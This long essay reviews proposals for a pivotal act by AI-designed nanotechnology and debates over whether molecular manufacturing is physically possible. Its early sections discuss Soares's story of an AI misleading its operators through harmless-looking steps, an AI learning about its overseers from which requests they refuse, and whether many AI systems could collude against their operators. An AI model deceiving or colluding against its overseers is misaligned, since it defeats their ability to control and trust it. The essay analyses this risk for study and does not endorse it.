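Unless the AI can skip experiments, its designs have to pass through a laboratory with suppliers and staff. *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), a story by Nate Soares of MIRI, shows how people then become part of the engineering problem. In the story, developers set a young AI to work on something like a bacterium with a diamondoid shell. This is only an intermediate step, which a laboratory can check, toward operations that enhance human brains. The operators hope those operations will be pivotal. The AI sends lists of experiments to a biology laboratory run by people, who inspect unusually long lists before acting on them. The developers originally wanted the AI only to assist human engineers, but the first versions that could do the hard parts could also go much further alone. With competitors close behind, the developers said they had no choice but to let them.

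The developers in Soares's story have also trained the AI not to think deceptively, and the story is about why that might fail. Soares argues that if misleading the operators would help the AI finish its task, that is a fact about its situation, not a property of particular thoughts. Training can make the AI avoid thoughts that look deceptive, but deception would still help, and an AI with good general methods of solving problems may come to exploit that through steps that each look harmless. Developers cannot train those methods away without making the AI useless for engineering. Soares called the story unlikely and overly specific, and did not say the problem was impossible to solve. Developers could build an AI for which deceiving people would not help, or understand its reasoning well enough to see where it was leading.

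The same difficulty applies to Yudkowsky's alarm. An AI that runs experiments has ordinary reasons to think about why results came late or why a supplier sent the wrong chemical, and the answers usually involve people. An alarm strict enough to catch every thought about people would probably go off early in the project. A looser one would have to distinguish harmless thoughts about people from harmful ones, which the restriction to nanotechnology was meant to make unnecessary. Robots could replace some of the staff, or a human team could act as an intermediary between the AI and the laboratory and pass on only measurements. Both would help, but the human team would slow the work, and the AI might still learn something about its overseers from which requests they refused.

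### What the machines are for

Yudkowsky's restriction covers both the technology and its "single application", and the application can require the AI to think about people even if the laboratory work doesn't. A faulty design on paper harms nobody until someone builds it, but machines released into the open have to deal correctly with whatever they meet, which was Yudkowsky's objection to melting all GPUs. Someone would have to specify what counts as a GPU, what to do about one inside a hospital scanner and when the machines should stop copying themselves. One reader of the 2022 discussion thought bacteria made it easy to believe in machines that copy themselves blindly, but gave much less support to machines that seek out processors specifically. The processors' owners would also resist, so the AI would have to plan against human opponents, and thoughts about opponents are among those that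 should set off the alarm.

Machines that stay in a laboratory avoid most of this. But the confined uses MIRI's researchers have described mostly involve brains, such as the scanner for emulating fifty researchers and the enhancement operations in Soares's story. This supports the commenter who doubted that an AI could design the necessary technologies without thinking about minds. In his reply, Yudkowsky addressed only whether such machines can exist, not what an AI would have to understand to make them useful.

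He could have given a better answer for brain scanning. Recording which cells connect, and which chemicals are at each junction, is a problem in cell biology and optics. An AI might solve it without knowing what any thought means, much as a person can copy a page in a language they can't read. Enhancement is more troublesome, because the AI would need some idea of what makes a brain think better and would have to learn from tests on people. Nanotechnology is therefore a safe subject only for some applications, and Yudkowsky's unpublished application may not be one of them.

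### Drexler's alternative

Drexler, who founded the field, rejects giving this work to one powerful agent. His report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), instead proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which AI systems are products of research and development that perform particular tasks with limited time and resources. Developing AI is itself a set of tasks, so AI can come to do that too. The collection of services can then become as general as any AGI, because it can supply a new service whenever someone needs one.

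In a 2018 talk with the same title, Drexler used translation as an example. Knowing history, chemistry and human motives helps a translator, and a machine could know more about all of these than any person while still only turning one text into another. In this approach, safety comes from limiting the task, and the AI can know as much about people as is useful. Yudkowsky wanted to limit the AI's knowledge as well, because he expected a powerful mind to be dangerous whatever job its programmers believed they had given it.

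Drexler worked the idea out for engineering design. He conceded that a good design system has the features that worried earlier writers, since it has to model the outside world, make plans and talk to people. His remedy was to divide the work:

- One system discusses with people what they want to build, and produces an informal description.
- Another turns the description into technical specifications.
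- At the core, systems propose candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the specifications, again and again. They keep useful results in a shared library.
- Further systems screen the finished designs and compare them with competing ones before anyone builds them. Experience with the products then informs later designs.

None of these systems is meant to improve itself or steer the world as a whole. Drexler expected real systems to be even more specialised, because designing a circuit has little in common with organic synthesis. He also thought human oversight would be useful, since finding out what people want is part of designing anything. Molecular machinery suits this arrangement fairly well. Drexler says existing simulation software can easily model it, so a second system could test a design without relying on the one that proposed it.

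All this fails if the systems cooperate against their operators. Drexler's 2025 *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts the 2019 report's argument that developers can prevent this. Collusion is hard to keep up among many systems with different histories and opposed goals, especially if they have few ways to communicate and know little about the overall situation. It is harder still if one defector can ruin it. Drexler argued that developers would want most of these conditions anyway, because competing designers and independent critics produce better designs.

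Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He wrote that it takes "a certain hubris" to imagine that people can get twenty systems much smarter than themselves to betray one another when all twenty would do better by cooperating. He argued that such systems could predict one another's choices in a way that people could not. Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires "something like a theorem". Another researcher expected large, carefully designed groups to resist collusion, but expected a pair of debating AIs to collude more reliably as they became superintelligent. If this researcher is right, the safety of Drexler's scheme depends on design details that his general argument does not settle.

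The services also have to deal with anyone who builds a dangerous agent later. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), Drexler accepts that someone will eventually build a self-improving agent and that this could go very badly, but hopes that superintelligent services will already be there to help people contain it. Yudkowsky asked in 2022 what systems weak enough to be safe could do to stop stronger ones six months later. Drexler answered that they could excel at engineering design, strategic planning and simulated contests between attackers and defenders. He proposed "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor", where Yudkowsky spoke of flipping it. People could use the systems to build strong defences first, with far more physical resources than any later attacker, and could restrict what that attacker could obtain.

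In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler argued that defensive technology does not have to be inherently stronger than offensive technology if countries deploy it on a much larger scale and verify that nobody is building the means to attack. He thought the change might take years, or only months in a fast scenario. He did not expect governments to agree to it now, and recommended preparing plans that they could adopt once the risks had frightened them enough. This approach would not need an agent that dominates the world, but Drexler admitted that it might need a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve. It also resembles a pivotal act more than his wording suggests, because limiting what every future opponent can obtain would be about as decisive as anything on Arbital's list. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to cooperate to that extent.

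MIRI's researchers doubted that the services could do the hard part. Soares wrote in 2022 that when a system becomes generally capable, its alignment is likely to break because alignment does not generalise as well as abilities do. In a reply to Drexler, he argued that either the services lack what makes intelligence powerful, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Another critic accepted that specialised systems could be powerful enough, but thought that less careful developers would build an integrated system first unless the specialised approach received a hundred times the resources.

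Later developments have partly supported the critics. By 2023 the leading laboratories were building a few large general models, whereas Drexler's report had led readers to expect many specialised ones. Drexler's later scheme allows for this because it divides up roles rather than abilities, so one very capable model could fill any of them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) he also pointed out that developers now routinely combine several models and tools into larger systems. Both points are accurate, but a general model designing nanosystems would still know a great deal about people, and Drexler has to rely on the structure around the model to keep that knowledge harmless.

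Drexler disagrees with the single-agent plan, but not because he doubts molecular manufacturing. In 2026 he still described it as realistic, though outside what most people find credible. *Drexler's Nanotech Software* reports that he has helped to launch free software that lets human designers model atomically precise machines. But he now expects molecular manufacturing to matter less in the future than Yudkowsky did. He wrote that advances in robotics, production and automated research would extend people's abilities in much the same direction, so "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary". If he is right, a group that wanted to secure the world could start with machines that engineers already know how to build.

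## Whether the machines are physically possible

People who argue about whether Drexler's machines are possible often mean different things. Some mean that physics allows them, so the atoms would stay where the design puts them and the parts would move as intended. Others mean that someone could build them, starting from existing tools. A pivotal act also requires the machines to do the job better than living cells, since otherwise the operators could use modified cells instead. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that physics rules the machines out. Most later critics have accepted that physics may allow them, but have doubted that anyone could build them or that they would improve on biology.

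### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley set out his objection in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001). A chemical bond depends on all the atoms near it as well as the two it joins. To insert one atom correctly, he argued, a robot would have to control every neighbouring atom too, with a separate arm for each. But the reaction happens in a region about one nanometre across, and the arms are made of atoms too, so they would not fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atom bonds to the arm that carries it and the arm often cannot release it in the right spot.

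Drexler replied in an open letter that nobody had proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), published in *Chemical & Engineering News*, contains the letter and three more between the two men. Drexler wrote that he had always proposed to position whole reactive molecules. The atoms inside a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours while it reacts, so fingers aren't needed to hold them. Enzymes do precise chemistry this way, as do ribosomes, the cell structures that build proteins.

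Smalley's "fat fingers" objection fails, at least as a general proof of impossibility. He agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, and then asked how it would work inside a robot.

Sticky fingers are a more serious problem, because a tool that carries atoms by a bond has to break that bond to release them. The computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, reviewed a paper in which researchers simulated one such tool. It holds a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms, presses the pair onto a diamond surface and pulls away. Attaching the pair to the surface releases about 3 electronvolts (eV, a unit of energy suited to single bonds), so that step works. Pulling the tool off the pair takes about 5 eV, which is more than it would take to tear the pair back off the surface. In the simulation, the tool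 failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. The same paper found that two loaded tools would fuse if they met tip to tip.

A later paper reported a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. If the simulation is right, a designer can overcome stickiness by choosing suitable atoms for the tip. Enzymes refute Smalley's claim that no choice of atoms would work, since they routinely release their products. But they do so in water and often hold molecules by weak forces, which a tool for building diamond could not rely on.

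### Chemistry without water

In his next letter, Smalley argued that a robot that uses enzymes needs water inside it and cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Biology makes no silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium, so he asked how such a robot would ever make a radio or a laser. A robot that works without water, he argued, needs a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

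Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. Holding two molecules in the best orientation would also speed up the reaction, because they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second. A machine that performs a million steps a second would thus allow over a million collisions per step. Drexler also pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes in solution or from vapour, and he wanted to add control over position to these methods.

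Smalley agreed that an arm could push two molecules together and get a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and an arm controls only a few of the many directions they can go. Drexler had written that if one reaction gives the wrong product, the designer should choose different conditions or a different target. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of workable reactions was anything but "a very, very short list".

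By this point Smalley and Drexler were disagreeing about how many dependable reactions were available, and neither tried to estimate the number in the letters. Smalley gave no calculation to show that it is small. Drexler did not need it to be large, since a factory that builds with a few kinds of stiff part could manage with a few dependable reactions, but he did not present a complete set that would make all the parts of a factory. There are certainly limits to where atoms can be placed. Scientific American's *Plenty of Room Indeed* recalls that Richard Feynman, the physicist whose 1959 talk inspired Drexler, had warned that nobody can put atoms where they would be chemically unstable. The exchange ended with Smalley accusing Drexler and the people around him of having frightened children.

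### How far heat moves a tool

Quantum uncertainty worried some early critics, but the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote nanotechnology, regards heat as a far more relevant limit. Drexler's central calculation treats the tip of a tool as a weight on a spring. At temperature T, the spring stores an average energy of ½kT for each direction in which the tip can move, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A spring of stiffness s that stretches by a distance σ stores ½sσ². Setting the two equal gives the typical distance by which the tip strays in that direction:

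σ = √(kT/s).

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the thermal energy kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. Thermal motion displaces a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres, and one with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre by about 0.2 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long, so the softer tool moves by more than a bond length and the stiffer one by a small fraction of it. Cooling a tool to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, only halves the displacement, whereas making it a hundred times stiffer reduces the displacement to a tenth.

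Neighbouring carbon atoms on a diamond surface can be about 0.25 nanometres apart. If a tool hits the wrong atom whenever it strays more than half that distance along the line between them, the stiff tool will miss less than once in a billion attempts, and the soft one more than half the time. The halfway rule is crude because the true boundary depends on the reaction, but any reasonable boundary would still show a contrast between the two tools. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes what a stiff enough arm might look like. It is 100 nanometres long, contains a few million atoms and has about a hundred moving parts.

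Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield who wrote the book *Soft Machines*, accepted this method. But he pointed out in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2005) that *Nanosystems* applies it only to the tip of a positioning arm. The arm's support shakes too, and when one spring sits on another, the squares of their displacements add. If the stiff tool stands on a mount with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, the tip strays by nearly 0.07 nanometres and, under the same crude rule, misses about one time in sixteen. The simulations Jones had seen held the mountings still, so he wanted simulations of whole machines in which the mountings could move.

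In *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, an online discussion of Jones's criticisms, a defender of Drexler replied that scanning probe microscopes routinely position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. This is true, and it shows that heat does not rule out accurate positioning. But these microscopes have frames of ordinary size that keep the tip steady, and the arms inside a nanofactory would have no such frames.

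### Getting the right reaction

A tool in exactly the right place can still cause the wrong reaction. The incoming molecule might attach by the wrong atom, for instance, or pull a hydrogen atom off the surface. The calculation of thermal displacement leaves all of this out. When two reactions compete, the one with the lower energy barrier happens more often, and roughly

(wrong reactions ÷ right reactions) = e^(−ΔE/kT),

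where ΔE is the difference between the barriers. The standard in *Nanosystems* is fewer than about one error in 10^15 operations. At room temperature this takes a ΔE of about 35kT, or 0.9 eV, which is a quarter of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. A stiff tool helps if the wrong reaction is at a neighbouring site, because the tool would have to bend to get there. It helps much less if both reactions can happen at the same site, and then everything depends on the choice of molecules. This is Smalley's short list again, in a form that chemists can calculate for one reaction at a time.

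Drexler told Smalley that suitably chosen molecules would react at megahertz rates, meaning at least a million steps per second, with the reliability of switches in a computer. How reliable they need to be depends on the size of the product. If each of N operations fails with probability p, then

P(no errors) ≈ e^(−Np).

At an error rate of one in a billion operations, only 37% of machines with a billion atoms would be free of errors. At one in 10^15, about one machine in a million would have a flaw. But a kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms, so a factory that placed them one at a time at this lower error rate would still get 50 billion of them wrong. Drexler's solution is to include spare parts, so that a product keeps working when some of its components fail. Ordinary factories and computers depend on the same principle.

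The claimed output is plausible if the reactions work. An arm of three million atoms that places a million atoms per second handles its own weight every three seconds, or 1,200 times its weight in an hour. A factory making a kilogram an hour would therefore need less than a gram of such arms, plus everything that supports and supplies them. Waste heat is a tighter limit, because a factory working at this speed must remove another 2.2 kilowatts for every electronvolt per atom that the process wastes.

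### Surfaces, friction and the vacuum

Jones had several other objections, most of them about surfaces. A very small part is nearly all surface, and the atoms on a clean surface seldom stay where a simple model puts them. They shift into lower-energy arrangements, which physicists call reconstruction. Some small diamond clusters, for example, end up coated in graphite-like carbon. The gears and bearings in drawings of nanomachines also have strained bonds, which makes such changes more likely. Jones allowed that a part might be good enough if it changed slowly, but said that someone had to calculate this for each part.

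The defenders propose covering the surface with other atoms, usually hydrogen, so that no carbon atom has an unused bond. Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* reports that most diamond nanocrystals treated this way do not turn to graphite. The defender in the online discussion cited adamantane, whose molecules are cages of ten carbon atoms with hydrogen on the outside and stay intact even when it melts at 270°C. So physics clearly allows some small diamond-like parts. Jones expected trouble mainly with shapes that depart from simple compact clusters, and a gearbox needs many such shapes.

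Friction may be worse than Drexler assumed. Clean diamond surfaces slide past each other easily, but the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low where Jones could compare them with detailed simulations. A nanofactory would have an enormous area of sliding surface and would run at high power, so even slight friction could heat the parts and push their atoms toward new arrangements. Heat is also a concern for Drexler's electric motor, in which electrons have to jump across a small gap between parts. The current changes steeply with the width of the gap, which heat keeps altering. Jones noted that the published design was only an outline, and nobody had specified its materials.

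Keeping stray water and oxygen out of the vacuum may be the hardest of these problems. Foresight replied to Jones that the gears would sit inside sealed housings, but raw material still has to enter and products have to leave. The main evidence that a molecular pump can be selective comes from cells, and Jones argued that cells' pumps work only because they are flexible. These pumps also make mistakes that the cell can tolerate, such as a calcium pump letting through some sodium.

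One of Jones's readers proposed aiming for a rigid filter that admits acetylene and rejects everything else with "six sigma" reliability, an industrial standard that allows 3.4 failures per million. A billion-atom machine contains the carbon from 500 million acetylene molecules. If 3.4 in every million molecules that got through the filter were the wrong kind, about 1,700 wrong molecules would reach the tools for each machine. A second filter of the same quality, with unrelated failures, would reduce this to less than one per hundred machines. Filters in series could therefore achieve purity on paper, but nobody had a detailed design for even one.

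Jones did not say that any of this was impossible. He described his list as the review he would write of a $50 million proposal to develop the technology. He would reject the proposal, but suggest $2 million for preliminary studies and invite the applicants back in two years. The Nanofactory Collaboration welcomed his criticisms and those of Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, and included them in a list of unsolved problems it had kept since 2001. The two sides were closer than Drexler and Smalley had been, because they agreed on most of the problems and disagreed about how likely anyone was to solve them all.

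### What the 2006 review could not predict

In 2003 Drexler asked for an independent scientific review. The closest thing to one is a chapter in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the US government's nanotechnology programme. Its committee had to judge whether molecules can assemble themselves into materials and devices, and chose to consider molecular manufacturing as well.

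The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices, but not for very complex ones. In simple self-assembly nothing corrects mistakes, so the chance of a serious one grows with the number of parts until almost no product works. Cells and factories avoid this by restricting how parts can move and removing defective ones before the next stage, and molecular manufacturing would do the same. The committee wrote that for molecular manufacturing to be a practical way to make large objects, it would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency.

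The committee acknowledged that Drexler and others had given technical arguments that all three were attainable, and it identified no physical law against them. But it concluded that no one could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could perform, or how accurate, fast and efficient they would become. Theorists could calculate figures but had no experiments to check them against. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to real systems. The Foresight Institute presented the review to its supporters as a call for such work.

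The calculations in *Nanosystems* make it hard to maintain that heat or quantum mechanics rules out every machine proposed for molecular nanotechnology. But they do not show that any particular set of parts, reactions and filters would work together, and a factory that can copy itself needs a complete set that does.

### Living cells as proof

Drexler's most persuasive argument has always been his first, from 1981, that cells already run on molecular machines. If undirected evolution could produce these from soft proteins, engineers with better materials ought to be able to do more.

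The chemist George Whitesides drew a different lesson in the same 2001 issue of *Scientific American* as Smalley's article. Cells repeat a single kind of reaction to string small molecules into a chain, which then folds itself into a working machine, so they never place atoms one by one in three dimensions. Whitesides thought this method was probably the most efficient possible, and expected new nanomachines to look much like biological ones. Biologists had found that some 300 genes are enough for a cell to copy itself, but nobody knew how many gears and levers that corresponded to.

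Whitesides also repeated the objection about fingers, and Drexler's reply about molecules applies here too. Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and five colleagues wrote a rebuttal, which Zyvex's *Scientific American (September 2001)* recommended over the magazine to the nanotechnology company's visitors. Whitesides's broader point did not depend on fingers, and he was careful not to overstate it. Researchers had shown that one enzyme catalyzed its reaction as well as any catalyst could, but nobody had looked for a better alternative to most enzymes or to anything more complicated.

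In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), Jones explained biology's designs by the physics of small objects in water. Surrounding molecules constantly batter them, and their surfaces stick together strongly. A rigid machine has to resist both effects, but proteins use them: random motion carries molecules to where they are needed, and attraction between surfaces folds chains and joins parts. Jones did not think that Drexler's approach contradicted any physical law, but he thought it was the least likely way to get results because it worked against these effects.

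Cells therefore come close to proving that par-biology nanotechnology is possible. They show that physics allows soft, programmable machines that copy themselves in water, and they give engineers working parts to start from. They are much weaker evidence for a diamondoid factory in a vacuum. They show that molecular machinery can exist and that a molecule can follow coded instructions, but every example is wet and flexible. Freitas and Merkle discuss the common objection that things at this scale are too "wiggly, squishy, and sticky" for gears and levers. Cells are no counterexample, because they have all three properties.

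The existence of cells also does not show that soft machines can be used to build hard ones. Jones objected that Drexler's plan to do this means moving between two incompatible environments and two incompatible styles of design, and he could not see how it would happen. He asked for a concrete proposal because he thought nobody could judge the plan without one.

Yudkowsky argues that diamond machines could be useful even though evolution never produced them, because evolution can only reach a design through a series of small changes, each useful in itself. A freely turning wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, and he knew of only three cases in which evolution had produced the pair. Intelligent designers can change both at once. The argument is sound, and it removes a reason for thinking that nothing better than cells is possible, but anyone defending a particular machine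 still has to show that it works.

### The argument about covalent bonds

In 2023 Yudkowsky and titotal argued publicly about how much better than cells such machines could be. Yudkowsky had been saying for years that weak van der Waals forces, "static cling", hold proteins together, and that a superintelligence could build covalently bonded equivalents of biology. By then he preferred the term "covalently bonded" bacteria, because he found that "diamondoid" led people to object that nobody knows how to build a diamond lattice mechanically.

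As titotal pointed out, biology is full of covalent bonds. A protein is a chain of amino acids joined by covalent bonds. Hydrogen bonds do the most to hold the chain's folds in place, but van der Waals forces also contribute, as do further covalent links between distant parts of the chain in many proteins. Breaking covalent bonds typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole, compared with about 10 for hydrogen bonds and 4 or less for van der Waals forces. titotal thinks anyone with a background in chemistry would stop listening on hearing Yudkowsky's phrase.

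Yudkowsky replied that a structure is as strong as its weakest link. Steel beams joined with tape are only as strong as the tape, and a blade can cut flesh without breaking its strongest bonds. He admitted that bone did not fit this account, because the bonds in its mineral are about as strong as those in diamond. Bone is weaker mainly because it is full of irregularities. A protein engineer who joined the discussion found the slogan false as chemistry but a good analogy. The engineer could imagine a protein-like molecule whose shape depended entirely on covalent bonds, and expected it to work over a wider range of temperatures and in many liquids besides water.

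Titotal was right on the facts, and Yudkowsky's wording was misleading. But the idea behind it is reasonable, since physics almost certainly allows materials stronger and more heat-resistant than protein. It is less clear how much a machine would gain from them. Diamond is very hard but brittle, and bone resists cracking at least as well as an ordinary diamond crystal does. One physicist in the discussion thought that the best conceivable composite of diamond and graphene would outperform the strongest biological materials by less than a factor of ten, a much smaller advantage than the ratio between the bond strengths suggests.

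Weak bonds also let an enzyme hold a molecule lightly, change shape around it and release it, which titotal doubted a stiff structure could do. A chemist replied that some small catalysts work even though they are rigid and fully covalent. This adds to the reactions that hard machines might be able to carry out, although a catalyst floating in a flask is very different from a tool on an arm.

### Materials and energy

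Another critic argued in 2023 that microscopic machines able to copy themselves in the open are unlikely to outdo living cells, partly because of the materials they would need. Algae need only traces of iron, yet a shortage of it often limits their growth, so a machine made largely of metal would soon run out of material. In air or water, each new layer of a metal such as aluminium would oxidise before the next one covered it, leaving a solid lump of oxide. Diamond doesn't corrode, but at ordinary temperatures nothing can remove carbon atoms from it once they are in place, so the critic questioned how a machine inside a diamond shell could divide.

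The critic's main argument was that a rigid arm would be redundant. A machine that lives off its surroundings has to turn air, water and minerals into the molecules its tools use. This takes selective catalysts, which the critic believed must be flexible, organic and wet, as enzymes are. The machine would therefore need most of the parts of a cell before it could build anything with a rigid arm, and it would need the arm only to make more arms. A vacuum compartment would require pumps, which would use so much energy that the machine could not compete with bacteria.

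Several readers replied that the critic had considered one change to biology at a time, when a designer could make many at once. Electricity or a moving rod could deliver power through the wall of a vacuum chamber, so no fuel molecules would need to cross. Another suggestion was to use both kinds of machine, wet ones to multiply and dry ones to make valuable things that cells cannot, such as fast computers.

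A rough calculation suggests that energy alone does not rule out fast copying. A cube of diamond one micrometre across contains 1.8 × 10^11 carbon atoms. Extracting that much carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 1.2 × 10^-7 joules, and full sunlight delivers 10^-9 joules per second to one face of the cube. A machine of this size could therefore collect enough energy to extract the carbon for a copy of itself in about two minutes if it used all the light, or about twenty if it used a tenth. The pumps and motors would need additional energy, and the critic may be right that they would use far more than the chemistry does.

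Even if the machines worked, they might not copy themselves much faster than living things do. *Engines of Creation* describes an assembler that would copy itself in about seventeen minutes, on generous assumptions, and the bacterium *E. coli* takes about twenty in a rich broth. The advantage of hard machines would have to come from what they could make or survive.

Nearly all these objections apply to machines that operate in the open. A nanofactory on a laboratory bench would get purified chemicals, mains electricity and cooling from its operators. It would not need to find iron in the sea, and it would not matter if it used a hundred times as much energy as a bacterium. A pivotal act that relied on machines roaming the world and melting GPUs would therefore have to overcome every problem on the critic's list, whereas one that used a factory to make parts for a brain scanner would face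 only the problems of chemistry, surfaces and vacuum that Smalley and Jones raised.

### How likely the machines are to be possible

Commenting on titotal's first article, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave an 80% chance that some arrangement of diamondoid material would make a general-purpose factory able to copy itself. He gave 95% if the factory could use any material but still had to be far more impressive and programmable than ordinary life. For diamondoid, titotal gave 0 to 10%, because a single unworkable step would ruin the process and simulations had already identified several steps that might be unworkable. With all materials allowed, titotal thought it more than 95% likely that something could copy itself and be more impressive than bacteria, but had "no idea how impressive the limits of possibility are".

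Both of them said these were personal guesses. They disagree by a factor of eight or more about diamond but hardly at all about the broader class. These estimates cover only what physics allows. Kokotajlo separately put the chance that people would actually see a very powerful nanofactory of some kind at about 50%, and a diamondoid one at about 5%, since a merely adequate material would probably be much easier to find than the best one. Specialists have not converged since then, and in 2026 Drexler was confident while the review by Bradford and colleagues was sober.

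A single-task plan that insists on diamondoid machines therefore depends on an assumption to which informed people assign probabilities from nearly 0 to 80%, and those estimates don't account for whether the machines could be ready in time. A plan that can use any material is much more likely to be physically possible, but it has to name a job that such machines could do. Machines only slightly better than bacteria might still help to map a brain, but they could not make the fast computers needed to run fifty emulated researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. The operators would have to get those computers from an ordinary chip factory.

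## What laboratories have built so far

Nobody has built a nanofactory. Laboratories have achieved some of the steps it would need, but in different materials and under very different conditions. The main attempt to work in diamond ended before anyone placed an atom. A Canadian company can now add carbon atoms to silicon two at a time, at chosen sites, at temperatures close to absolute zero. Chemists have made far larger numbers of molecular machines in solution, and some DNA structures copy themselves, but each kind does one narrow job.

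### Diamond

Freitas and Merkle informally started what became the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2000. According to titotal, the group planned four stages: show that diamond mechanosynthesis works, use it to build complex structures under computer control, run many such processes in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. The Collaboration's own list puts design software fourth, to be developed alongside the other three. The group hoped to finish three stages by 2023 but did not finish the first.

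The group never had much money. Participants gave time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and about $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, whereas the group thought $1 million to $5 million a year would be ideal. It therefore relied on inexpensive calculations for nearly all of its work.

Much of that work concerned the germanium-tipped tool described in the previous section. titotal compares its job to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand away. In the first simulation, the pair of carbon atoms stayed on the surface in only one trial out of five. The researchers thought this was good enough to prove the concept but not to manufacture anything, and a short calculation shows why. If each placement succeeds one time in five, the chance that ten in a row succeed is

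(1/5)^10 ≈ 1.0 × 10^-7,

or about one in ten million. Ten placements add only twenty atoms, and a cube of diamond one nanometre across contains about 176. Five trials are too few to fix the rate, which could easily be 5% or 60%. But even at 60%, ten in a row would succeed only about once in 165 attempts.

In a later simulation, Peng, Freitas and colleagues (2006) got a much better result. Their paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, reports that the germanium tool worked even at room temperature, while a silicon version worked at 80 kelvin but not at room temperature. They also simulated placing a second pair of carbon atoms one space away from the first, and then a third pair in the gap. According to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the work took more than 100,000 hours of processor time (over eleven years on a single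 processor) for a surface of 200 atoms.

Peng and colleagues also calculated how far off target the tool could be and still work. An isolated pair could land up to 0.05 nanometres away in one direction and 0.1 in the other, but the pair that filled the gap could be off by only 0.03 nanometres in its tighter direction. At room temperature, heat moves a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres, so it would exceed the 0.03-nanometre limit about one time in seven. Halving the movement, as the researchers did for their own tool by adding a crossbar to the handle, would reduce this to about one in 300. These figures are rough, because a tool vibrates many times during one contact and the forming bond may pull the carbon into place. They suggest that filling gaps in a crowded structure needs a stiffer tool than placing atoms on an empty surface.

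In 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration finished designing a set of nine tools and 65 reaction sequences for making diamond, graphene and the tools themselves, having also calculated the likely side reactions. This answered in detail Smalley's complaint that the list of dependable reactions would be very short, but nobody had carried out any of the reactions.

Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham was the only experimental group to join the project. In a 2004 debate with a supporter of the technology, Moriarty had called even the most basic reaction "practically near-impossible", partly because he did not see how an experimenter would find one molecular tool with another. He still thought the research was worth doing, and in October 2008 his group began a five-year programme of experiments with $3 million in funding.

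Moriarty told titotal that the group spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poor images with its atomic force microscope, which detects the force between a surface and a very fine tip. The tip often loses its atomically sharp end. On silicon, experimenters can restore it by pushing it into the surface or applying a voltage pulse, which leaves fresh silicon on the end. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas heating silicon to about 1,200°C and letting it cool reliably produces large flat areas. Without clear images, the group could not have told whether a carbon atom had landed in the right place.

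After about a year, the group switched to silicon, where it used a tip to operate a mechanical switch on the surface by force alone but did not deposit any atoms. The diamond work stopped before anyone could test the calculated reactions, so its failure is not evidence that those reactions would not work. It does show that years of simulation had not prepared the group for an ordinary problem with its instruments.

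### Moving atoms with a probe

Experimenters had been moving single atoms on other surfaces since 1990, when Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM spelled the company's initials in xenon on nickel. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses a surface by measuring the tiny current between the surface and a sharp tip. Xenon atoms do not bond chemically to the metal, so the tip can drag them easily, but a structure made this way would fall apart if it warmed up.

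*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes how researchers moved on to covalent bonds. They cover a silicon surface with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and use electrons from the microscope's tip to knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. When they let in a gas, its molecules react only at the bare sites. Researchers have used this method to make transistors that depend on a single phosphorus atom, as well as parts for experimental quantum computers. It works for only a few elements, chiefly phosphorus and arsenic. The tip determines where the gas molecules react but does not guide them into place, and they arrive in random orientations.

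Force alone can also break and make strong bonds. In 2003, researchers at Osaka University pressed a silicon tip onto one atom of a silicon surface until the atom came loose and stuck to the tip. They then pressed the tip into the hole and put an atom back, without applying any voltage. Zyvex Labs' *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, a patent based on a 2004 application, describes this experiment and the limits of the tools then in use, which worked only near absolute zero and took minutes or hours for each operation.

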